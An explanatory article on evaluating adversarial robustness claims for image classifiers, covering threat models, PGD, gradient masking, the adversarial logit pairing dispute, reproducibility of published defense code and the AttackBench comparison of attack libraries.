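# Public re-implementations of adversarial attacks and defenses, and how they are used to check robustness claims

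## What a robustness claim says, and why someone else must re-run it

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Much of the research on them concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. One common classifier, ResNet-50, can learn the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) changed each pixel in a photograph of a digital clock by at most 16 levels on a 256-level scale, and the network labelled the altered picture "space heater".

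Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for why such small changes are enough. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker changes each of n pixels by a small amount ε, in whichever direction favors the wrong answer, and the weights have average size m. The sum then shifts by ε·m·n. This shift can be large even when ε is small, because a photograph has many thousands of pixels. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness. They demonstrated it by changing the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, gave to a picture, using changes about as small as an 8-bit image can record.

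A defense is any change to a model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to keep its answers correct under attack. A paper that proposes a defense usually reports how often the defended model still answers correctly when attacked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states that other researchers quickly show most such papers to be incorrect.

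### What the claim contains

A robustness claim is meaningless without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The targeted attack is harder, so robustness to targeted attacks alone is a weaker claim.

The rule on permitted changes usually takes the form of a perturbation set. Write x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the change that the attacker adds. The set is

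Δ = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

that is, all changes whose size, measured in a chosen norm, does not exceed the perturbation budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so it lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily if the rest stay nearly as they were. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real attackers poorly. Their defense of the convention is that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

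Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly for every δ in Δ. This is hard to measure because there are too many δ to try them all. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If each value may move by up to 8 levels in either direction, the attacker can choose among roughly 10 to the power 3,780 pictures. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact robust accuracy is intractable in general. Researchers instead search for a δ that makes the model misclassify the image, and this search is called an attack.

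What the attacker knows determines how they can search for adversarial examples. A white-box attack may use the model's weights and its gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker does not have the weights but may be able to query the model. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, which often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers have followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the nineteenth century.

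An attacker with that knowledge can mount an adaptive attack, one designed for the specific defense. Carlini (2018) explains the need for adaptive attacks in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, using a toy cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Anyone can break it by shifting back 13. If the designer changes the shift to 14, the old attack fails, but the cipher is as weak as before.

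The attacker must also stay within the threat model. If a paper claims robustness to changes of ℓ2 size up to 1.5, an adversarial example of size 3 does not refute that claim, though it may be worth knowing about.

### How the standard attack searches

Most evaluations start from projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for ℓ∞ limits. The attack needs a loss L, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and it repeats one update:

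xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, sign keeps only the gradient's direction (+1 or −1) for each pixel, α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range.

For example, a picture might have three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200. A budget of ε = 8 limits them to the ranges 92 to 108, 142 to 158 and 192 to 208. PGD starts at a random point within these ranges, say (107, 145, 203). If the gradient there is (0.4, −0.1, −0.9), its signs are (+1, −1, −1), and a step of α = 2 leads to (109, 143, 201). The first pixel is now above its limit of 108, so the projection moves the point to (108, 143, 201). The attack then computes a new gradient at this point and takes another step. After the last step, the evaluator checks whether the label has changed and, if not, may restart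 from another random point.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues had used earlier, takes a single step of full size ε from the original image. It needs little computation but is a much weaker attack.

PGD also serves as a defense. In adversarial training, the developer runs the attack on each batch of training images and trains the network on the altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way with ε = 8 and then attacked it by several methods:

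| Attack on the same network | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The rows of the table all describe the same network and differ only in the attacker's effort, which changes the number a paper could have reported.

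An attack proves that an image is vulnerable when it finds a δ in Δ that changes the label, but its failure doesn't prove that the image is robust, since another attack may succeed. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and the bound may be very loose. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

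Stronger attacks can lower the accuracy found by even a careful evaluation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group with a stronger set of attacks. Its accuracy without attack was 87.14%, so it may not be the identical network. Under attack, they measured 44.04%, compared with the reported 47.04%. This three-point drop is small by the standards of the field, which is one reason adversarial training kept its reputation when other defenses lost theirs.

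Certified methods give a lower bound on true robust accuracy by proving, for particular images, that no permitted change alters the label. This bound can be close to the upper bound found by attacks. For one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%. That leaves about 64 of the 10,000 test images that are neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. But certificates do not replace attacks, because the proven bound is usually far below the true value unless the developer trained the network to be certifiable, and exact proofs do not scale to large networks. Certificates also cover only the images that someone has checked, and most of the defenses with the highest measured robustness have no certificates.

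An upper bound is most misleading under gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Simply multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause gradient masking. The logits keep their order, so the classifier's decisions don't change. But the probability of the top label comes so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow.

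Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 model. A self-tuning form of PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only slightly, from 81.30% to 79.67%, while their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. The model's developers had reported a similar figure, 43.17%, but anyone who ran only the PGD attack would have overstated the model's robustness by almost 40 points.

Other defenses relied on masked gradients, mostly unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading conference, and found masked gradients in seven. They broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model set in its own paper.

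Such errors survive because a failed attack looks the same whether the defense works or the attack has a fault. The inventor of a defense has spent months hoping that attacks will fail. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to reverse that attitude when they evaluate their own defense and try as hard as they can to break it. An outsider does not have to make that switch but needs access to the model or the code.

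### What others can check, and with which code

A re-run executes the original code or checkpoint (the saved weights of a trained model) again. If it produces the published number, that number is reproducible, but results from a weak attack can be as reproducible as those from a strong one. A re-implementation is new code for a published method, written from the paper. It shows whether the paper describes the method completely, though if the results differ, the error may be in either the new code or the original work. A re-evaluation directly tests a robustness claim by measuring the defense against an attack not used in the original evaluation. In practice, researchers combine these methods. For example, a researcher without access to a checkpoint must re-implement and retrain the defense before attacking it.

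The public code for this work comes in different forms:

- Attack libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox contain ready-made attacks for use on any suitable model, with differences in detail between them that can affect results.
- Repositories of re-implemented defenses let others attack methods whose inventors did not release everything. Athalye and colleagues published one for the defenses in their study, and rebuilding those defenses took them five times as long as the security evaluation itself.
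- Collections of checkpoints with a ranking, such as RobustBench, let a user load many defended models in the same way and compare them under one standard test.

The 2016 CleverHans paper argues for a shared attack library because benchmark results are not comparable when each group writes its own attack. High accuracy may mean that the model is robust or only that the attack was implemented poorly. A shared, inspected implementation removes many bugs, but users still have to choose the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts, and a 2018 dispute was over those settings.

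### The case of adversarial logit pairing

In March 2018 Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported a large advance on ImageNet, where earlier defenses had almost no effect against strong white-box attacks. Their method builds on adversarial training. For each training image x and its adversarial version x̃, it adds a penalty

λ · distance( f(x), f(x̃) )

where f gives the logits and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The network thus learns to produce similar logits for both pictures. Against targeted white-box attacks with ε = 16/255, they gave an accuracy of 27.9%. The best earlier defense in their comparison reached 1.5%, and their own version of plain adversarial training 3.9%.

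They used CleverHans to build eight kinds of attack, so neither home-made code nor a lack of variety explains what followed. But no attack ran for more than 10 steps, and no step moved a pixel by more than 2/255. Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most 20/255, barely more than the budget of 16/255, so an attack has little room to correct a step in the wrong direction.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first used the evaluation code from the same release and raised the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy markedly. They then wrote their own standard PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With the same budget and the same kind of target, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly,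 and the attack produced its target label in 98.6% of cases. Under untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. The defended model's loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary model's, and PGD took longer to climb it but still succeeded. Slowing the search gives no protection under the original paper's threat model, which limits the size of the change but not how long the attacker can search. Carlini argues more generally that no reasonable threat model lets an attacker compute 10 or 100 steps but not 1,000.

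The two figures do not describe the same model, though. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence and replied that the numbers in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. The papers support this, since the original describes an Inception-v3 network, while Engstrom and colleagues tested a residual network. The 0.6% figure therefore shows only that the released checkpoint was not robust, and no outsider could test the 27.9% figure. Carlini and colleagues later advised authors to release the exact model they had evaluated, because comparisons with a paper are otherwise much less useful.

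Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, noted that Engstrom and colleagues had tested only one model, trained without the mixture of clean and adversarial images that the original paper mainly recommended. They tested another released checkpoint, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet called Tiny ImageNet, along with several variants they retrained themselves. The released model kept 31.8% accuracy under PGD with 10 steps, 10.0% with 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when the attack also restarted 100 times. They used the CleverHans implementation of PGD throughout, so the whole drop came from the attack settings.

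Some of the retrained variants did better. With the recommended half-and-half mixture, logit pairing raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. With adversarial images only, logit pairing raised that accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about four points. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether these gains were real or another effect of a distorted loss surface. The method may have helped a little, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

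The baseline in that comparison was weak too. In December 2018, Xie and colleagues reported their own adversarial training on ImageNet, without logit pairing, using 128 graphics processors and 30 attack steps per training batch. Their larger ResNet-152 kept 39.2% accuracy under targeted PGD with 2,000 steps at ε = 16, and the last steps barely lowered its accuracy. Kannan and colleagues had obtained only 3.9% from plain adversarial training under a 10-step attack. The networks and training set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that Kannan and colleagues underrated plain adversarial training as well as overrating logit pairing.

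## Getting a published defense to run again, or retraining it

The dispute over adversarial logit pairing remained partly unsettled because outsiders could attack only a checkpoint that had not produced the published number. Before attacking a model, an evaluator therefore finds out which model the claim describes and obtains a copy that behaves as the paper reports.

### From the claim to a working copy

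The evaluator first writes down the claimed dataset, norm, ε, network, attack and resulting accuracy. Published descriptions of these details can be less exact than they look. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, trains a network to classify the original image correctly and adds a penalty if the network's prediction for an altered copy differs. Two groups later retrained it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, say the TRADES network has 28 layers, while Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, use 34 layers throughout, even for the network with the original code's settings.

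The budget also appears as both 0.031 and 8/255, which is about 0.0314. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES with each value, and corresponding results differ by up to 1.1 points. The differences go in both directions, so some of them are probably ordinary variation between training runs.

The evaluator then looks for a checkpoint, which removes any doubt about whether retraining reproduced the original model. RobustBench may already hold one. Otherwise, the evaluator uses the authors' code or, if that is unavailable, works from the text of the paper. Finding the code can take persistence. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, searched for the code of 744 security papers. GitHub hosted 95% of what they found, but some links appeared only in a reference list or on an author's website, and one only in a Twitter thread. About 1% of the papers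 promised code that never appeared or linked to an empty repository.

If the search fails, the evaluator asks the authors. This often works for adversarial defenses. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied thirteen defenses and obtained code for all of them, from public releases or on request. Requests were less successful in a neighboring field. *Zero-Interaction Security* (2019) examined five schemes that let devices recognize each other without user action, and none of the original papers had released code or data. When asked, one team supplied its code and another its data. The rest did not reply, or refused, citing privacy and intellectual property.

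The evaluator next checks the copy's fidelity by measuring its accuracy on unaltered images and repeating the paper's own attack with the paper's own settings. A stronger attack is worth trying only if both results are close to the published ones. Without this check, a new attack that cuts accuracy to 3% proves little, because the defense may be weak or the copy may be broken, and the paper's authors will suspect the copy.

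How closely the results should match the published ones depends on whether the evaluator runs the original checkpoint or retrains the model. The same checkpoint on the same images should give almost exactly the published clean accuracy, and even a one-point gap suggests a mistake such as feeding in pixel values on the wrong scale. The attacked accuracy may vary slightly, since PGD starts from random points. Retrained models vary more. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) cites an extreme case in which 16 identical training runs of LeNet5, a small network, ended with accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. At least one of those runs plainly failed, and an evaluator who had trained only that copy could not have judged the method from it.

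Rice and colleagues carried out a useful check on TRADES. They report error rates, and subtracting these from 100 gives the accuracies below:

| TRADES on CIFAR-10, under PGD | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published figure | 56.6% |
| Public code run again, best checkpoint | 55.9% |
| The same, attacked with their own implementation of PGD | 55.0% |
| Public code run again, end of training | 49.4% |

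The re-implementation was sound, since its best checkpoint came within 0.7 points of the published accuracy. The re-implementers' own PGD attack was slightly stronger and lowered accuracy by another 0.9 points. The choice of checkpoint affected the result far more than either of these differences.

The evaluator also records every deviation from the original. Rice and colleagues note, for example, that they ran the TRADES code with the learning-rate schedule of Mądry and colleagues. Software versions belong in this record too. *Zero-Interaction Security* describes a failure to reproduce one team's results even with that team's data and the same machine learning program. The program's default settings had probably changed between versions, causing the failure.

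### How often published code runs

Olszewski and colleagues collected 744 papers that trained a machine learning model and appeared at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. The papers cover adversarial examples and many other topics, including password guessing and malware detection. Only 298 of them (40%) came with code. The team followed the instructions supplied with the code, allowed up to an hour for repairs and ten hours for training, and accepted a result if it was within 5% of the published one.

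| Outcome for the 298 papers with code | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 56% |
| Ran and gave the published results | 20% |
| Ran but gave different results | 4% |
| Ran, but lacked inputs or outputs needed for a comparison | 18% |

The shares add up to only 98%, and the last group's share is closer to 22% based on the paper's counts by conference. Outsiders could regenerate the results of about 8% of all 744 papers.

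Only 17% of the code releases included a trained model, so most evaluators would have had to retrain. Outdated software was the most common obstacle. Some releases from as late as 2022 needed a version of TensorFlow that the standard installer no longer supplied. Others lacked files or directions. One had more than 70 files, no instructions and a commented-out main program. Another printed only "DONE!", although its paper claimed a gain in performance.

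An evaluator determined to test one particular defense will spend more than an hour on repairs, so these figures understate the chance of getting it to run. They are also too high in one respect, because the team did not check whether the code implemented the method correctly, and a program with a serious bug would count as a success if it printed the published number.

A newer count, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), found similar results across all topics at four other security conferences from 2013 to 2023. Of 2,009 papers, 579 had released code or data, and 35% of these releases ran. Only 3.9% of all papers had a release that reproduced the results, even with a looser tolerance of 10%. These figures don't show a decline, because the two counts cover different conferences and topics. For adversarial defenses, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini,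 Rando and colleagues, 2025) could reproduce 46 of 211 papers with public code.

Many defenses appear at machine learning and computer vision conferences, where papers commonly link to code but the release is often incomplete. *Position* (2026), which calls for results to be easier to verify, used a language model to count releases at five such conferences. In one group of 2,701 accepted papers, 1,851 linked to code, but only 946 supplied training code and 1,071 testing code.

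Some security conferences have committees that run the code of accepted papers and award badges. At USENIX Security, code that went through the committee worked more often, though the numbers were too small for a statistical test. The 2025 count found a benefit at one of two other conferences with such committees. But badges can go out of date quickly. When Olszewski and colleagues repeated the committee's checks on 19 papers from 2022, they agreed with the badges of 15. Most of the disagreements were due to changed software packages and missing access permissions.

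### What each route can show

| Route | What it can show | Typical cost | Objection left to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' checkpoint | Whether that model is robust | Hours | Another model trained by the same method would do better |
| Authors' code, retrained | Whether the method, as coded, produces a robust model | Days of computing, plus repairs | The new training run went badly or used unsuitable settings |
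| New code from the paper | Whether the written description is enough to produce a robust model | Often weeks | The new code is wrong |

An expert who has a checkpoint or complete working code can break a defense quickly. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) records one such session, which took about two and a half hours with source code that the defense's authors had shared. A successful attack on the right checkpoint settles the claim about that model but not whether the method has any value, a limit that Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge for the thirteen defenses they broke. They contacted each defense's authors, and all but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged the attacks.

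Retraining from the authors' code tests the method more broadly and preserves details that a reader might miss in the paper. The TRADES code, for example, stops training one epoch (one pass through the training images) after it lowers the learning rate. The computing power needed depends heavily on the dataset. Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 models, and many of their CIFAR-10 experiments needed only one or two consumer graphics cards. Adversarial training on ImageNet can take more than a hundred processors, so few outsiders can repeat it.

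Writing new code takes the most labor and gives a defense's authors their strongest objection. Athalye and colleagues spent far longer rebuilding defenses than attacking them. Many papers also leave out details. Of the 744 that Olszewski and colleagues read, 312 fully described settings such as the number of layers, and 267 did not describe them at all. Still, Olszewski and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to rebuild 255 machine learning papers from their text, which succeeded for 62%. That is much higher than the 20% they report for published code, though the papers, the period and the effort allowed all differ.

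An evaluator can weaken the objection by asking the original authors to check the new code. *Zero-Interaction Security* did this, resolving unclear points in the five schemes with their inventors. Matching the published accuracies also helps. If a copy never reaches them, its failure under attack is weak evidence about the original. DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform of re-implemented attacks and defenses, included a faulty version of adversarial training, so a low score there could be due to the platform's own error.

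### Retraining under equal conditions

Many papers claim that a new method is more robust than an older one. Testing this claim requires training both under the same conditions, because the older model may have had worse training. Attacking the new model would not reveal that difference.

Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the simplest candidate defense, the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, at ε = 8/255. They lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network classified 56.8% of test images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack. With further training, it kept improving on the training images but got worse on the test images, finishing at 48.6%. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Networks trained without adversarial examples rarely overfit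 this much, so researchers had good reason to train for as long as they could.

The effect appeared on every dataset tested. Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy fell between the best checkpoint and the end of training by 6.6 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and by 6.7 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet it fell by 22.8 points at ε = 4/255, although the final accuracy fluctuated widely.

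The published figure for TRADES was 56.6%, almost eleven points above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured for ordinary adversarial training under 20-step PGD, but it came from a model whose training had been stopped early. When Rice and colleagues also stopped ordinary adversarial training early, using what they describe as the same network and the same 20-step attack, they obtained 57.7%. They conclude that early stopping can match virtually all the recent improvements on adversarial training. The direct evidence for this broad claim is mainly this one comparison, though TRADES was among the strongest methods of the time.

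Picking the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images flatters the result, so the paper also reports a check that used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop. A smaller network chosen this way reached 53.1% accuracy, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The paper also tested other standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images. Only adding 500,000 images with machine-made labels gave a significant improvement over early stopping, raising accuracy to 59.8% when the two were combined.

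Early stopping does not explain the whole difference, because even without it, Rice and colleagues' network finished above Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%. Pang and colleagues noticed this discrepancy and reviewed the settings of 21 adversarial training methods. The methods used 30 to 300 epochs, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and three values of weight decay, a setting that pulls the network's weights towards zero during training.

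Pang and colleagues then varied such settings one at a time on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy with 10-step PGD and with AutoAttack, the stronger set of attacks from Croce and Hein. For ordinary adversarial training of one large network, weight decay had the following effect:

| Weight decay | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
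| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Accuracy on unaltered images barely changes, while accuracy under AutoAttack rises by almost six points. A retrained copy can therefore pass the first half of the fidelity check and still be much less robust than the original, so the evaluator also has to repeat the paper's attack.

TRADES also improved with a higher weight decay. At its original setting of 0.0002, it scored 50.94% under AutoAttack, below the 52.19% of ordinary adversarial training at 0.0005. With both methods at 0.0005, TRADES scored 53.83%, about 1.6 points higher than ordinary adversarial training. This qualifies the result of Rice and colleagues. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from unequal training, but a small part seems to remain under a stronger attack and matched settings.

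Some settings mattered less, and some effects depended on the method. For two forms of adversarial training that need less compute, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added only 1.1 and 1.4 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. A weak attack can also hide a loss of robustness caused by a training choice. When Pang and colleagues cut short the attacks used during training, a smaller network's accuracy rose by three to four points on unaltered images and fell by less than one point under 10-step PGD, but it fell by about two points or more under AutoAttack.

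Their results also show that a ranking of released checkpoints, though correct for those models, may undervalue a good method whose inventors chose poor training settings. Pang and colleagues therefore encourage others to re-implement earlier defenses with better-tuned training. They tested mainly on CIFAR-10 and warn that the best settings may not carry over to other datasets.

Later work supports that warning. By 2023 early stopping had become a default in adversarial training, according to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). The paper's experiments confirmed that it helps on the original CIFAR-10 images, where the best checkpoint came at around epoch 87 of 400. But after adding 20 million images from a generative model, the best checkpoint came at the end of training. Short training left the network underfitted, so a baseline that stopped early out of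 habit would be too weak when trained with the added images.

A weak baseline can mislead readers as much as a weak attack, and it is harder to detect. A weak attack overstates a model's robustness, but anyone with the checkpoint and a better attack can discover this. With a weak baseline, the accuracies reported for both models may be correct, yet the difference between them is little evidence of the new method's benefit. Even a perfect attack on both models would not reveal this problem. Only retraining the baseline would, and that takes more work and someone interested in improving an old method.

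### Simplified versions for study

Some re-implementations deliberately trade fidelity for simplicity. In 2020 Carlini and Alexey Kurakin released a self-study course through Google on evaluating adversarial robustness. Carlini, Rando and colleagues later used 24 defense implementations from it, all of them published defenses rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible.

Simplifying a defense removes many of the obstacles that stop published code from running, so students can spend their time on how the defense works and why an attack on it fails, instead of on old libraries and missing files. But a simplified version no longer tests the published number. If a change in weight decay alone can move robust accuracy by six points, a rewritten defense may differ considerably from the original. Carlini, Rando and colleagues caution that some defenses in their wider collection may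 be simplified or have poor settings, so a successful attack on one is not a definitive break of the published method.

Practice on clean code also leaves out much of the difficulty of a real evaluation. In early 2025, an AI agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course's defenses but only 13% of those in ordinary research code. An agent built on a different model broke 54% of the course's defenses and 21% of those in research code. The two collections do not contain exactly the same defenses, so the messiness of research code may not explain the whole gap. An attack that works on a simplified version is still a good starting point, and the evaluator can then try it on the original checkpoint.

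## Choosing and checking an implementation of an attack

Once a defense runs as its paper reports, the evaluator needs an attack. PGD takes only a few lines of code, but many attacks are more complicated, and evaluators often take them from a public library. The library's version is usually a re-implementation too, and its faults can do more damage than those in a re-implemented defense, because they make every defense tested with the attack look stronger than it is instead of misrepresenting a single method. DEEPSEC, the platform with the faulty adversarial training, also had faulty attacks.

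### The main libraries

CleverHans dates from 2016. Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot first maintained it, and the CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto later took over. Version 4.0.0 works with PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX, the three main programming frameworks for neural networks. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no commits (saved changes to the code) in the year to about mid-2025. The lab's instructions still list PyTorch 1.7 and Python 3.6 as the tested versions.

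Foolbox comes from Matthias Bethge's research group. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes its third version, which runs attacks directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. According to Ecosyste.ms, in June 2026 its latest release, 3.3.4, was more than two years old, but users had still downloaded it almost 14,000 times in a month.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, is the broadest of the libraries. Besides adversarial examples, it covers tampering with training data, copying a model through queries and extracting private training data. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, IBM started the project, donated it to the Linux Foundation and still leads development. ART also has the most recent release of the three libraries, version 1.20.1 from July 2025, which pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page still listed as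 the latest in June 2026. The 1.20 series no longer supports TensorFlow 1, as NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0* notes, so evaluators of older defenses may need an older version of ART.

Evaluators should also be careful about which files they open with ART. A 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-31229 Detail*, describes a flaw in ART versions up to and including 1.20.1. One component loads model weights without a safety restriction, so a malicious checkpoint could run code on the evaluator's machine.

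Three other libraries are built around PyTorch. TorchAttacks is a collection of attacks, DeepRobust contains both attacks and defenses, and Adversarial Library, by Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed, concentrates on attacks.

An old release can still be useful, since the mathematics of an attack does not change and old defenses often need old software. But if the maintainers have stopped updating it, newly found bugs may stay in the code.

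### How AttackBench compares implementations

Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, tested these six libraries together with the original code of many attacks. Their benchmark has five stages:

1. Choose a varied set of models. They used five CIFAR-10 models, including an undefended network, a certified defense and a defense with masked gradients, and four ImageNet models.
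2. Run every implementation on every chosen model under the same limit on computing.
3. Score each implementation on each model against the best result that any of them found.
4. Average an implementation's scores across the models.
5. Rank the implementations separately for each norm.

AttackBench tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, counting an implementation once for each norm it supports. The paper reports 815 experiments, but its detailed counts of 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 on four ImageNet models add up to only 650.

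The second stage limits each attack to 2,000 passes per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. PGD needs one of each per step, so it can take about 1,000 steps. Limiting the number of steps instead would favor attacks that make several passes per step or restart many times.

Cinà and colleagues enforce the limit without editing anyone's attack by putting each model inside a wrapper, code that passes images to the model and counts the passes. According to the extended version of their paper, once an image has used up its allowance, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running without an error but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found at any point, because many attack implementations return only the last image they tried,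 which may be worse than an earlier one.

Some attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, while others, including PGD, work within a fixed ε. To compare the two kinds, the benchmark runs each fixed-ε attack at several values of ε. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that works and one that does not, then narrows the range between them. The search has ten steps, which share the 2,000 passes.

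Cinà and colleagues kept each implementation's default settings, apart from these adjustments and a shorter run for one attack whose default would have exceeded the limit. The scores therefore reflect what a user gets without tuning.

### What the score measures

Let ρₐ(ε) be the robust accuracy that attack a finds at budget ε. At ε = 0 this is the clean accuracy ρ. As ε grows, the curve falls, and it falls faster for a better attack. The area under the curve up to some budget ε₀ is

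Aₐ = ∫₀^ε₀ ρₐ(ε) dε

A smaller area means a stronger attack. For comparison, Cinà and colleagues build an ideal attack from all the implementations they tested, taking for each image the smallest successful change that any of them found. They call its area A\* and set ε₀ to the smallest budget at which this ensemble fools the model on every image. The local optimality of an attack on one model is then

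local optimality = (ρε₀ − Aₐ) / (ρε₀ − A\*)

An attack that never succeeds has an area of ρε₀, so it scores 0. An attack that matches the ensemble on every image scores 1.

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 0.95 and ε₀ is 2.5, so their product is 2.375. If the attack's area is 1.20 and the ensemble's is 0.80, the score is (2.375 − 1.20) / (2.375 − 0.80), or about 0.75. Dividing each area by ε₀ gives the average robust accuracy over all budgets up to 2.5, which is 48% under the attack and 32% under the ensemble. An evaluator who used only this attack would overstate robustness by 16 percentage points on average, though the error at a particular ε could be larger or smaller.

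Global optimality is the average of these scores over the models, usually written as a percentage. It does not depend on a single conventional budget, such as 8/255, at which an attack might happen to do well. But it compares an attack with the best known result rather than the true minimum, so it cannot detect adversarial examples that every tested attack misses. No implementation reached 100%, so even the best one missed smaller changes that others found.

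### How far versions of one attack differ

The attack of Carlini and Wagner, known as CW, looks for a small ℓ2 change that alters the label. The extended paper gives results for five libraries' versions of it on the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model:

| Version of CW | Images misclassified, with no limit on ε | Local optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 99.2% | 95.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
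| Foolbox | 100% | 94.4 | 771 | 771 |
| Adversarial Library | 99.9% | 94.4 | 801 | 799 |
| TorchAttacks | 72.9% | 84.4 | 553 | 553 |
| ART | 61.2% | 68.8 | 476 | 1,523 |

With no limit on the size of the change, a working attack should eventually succeed on every image, because it could replace the whole picture. ART's version left almost four in ten images correctly classified. Cinà and colleagues found that its code computes the gradients of two logits separately, when one backward pass on their difference would be enough, so it completes fewer steps within the limit on passes. The TorchAttacks version used only about 1,100 of its 2,000 allowed passes on average, so the limit on passes alone cannot explain its failures.

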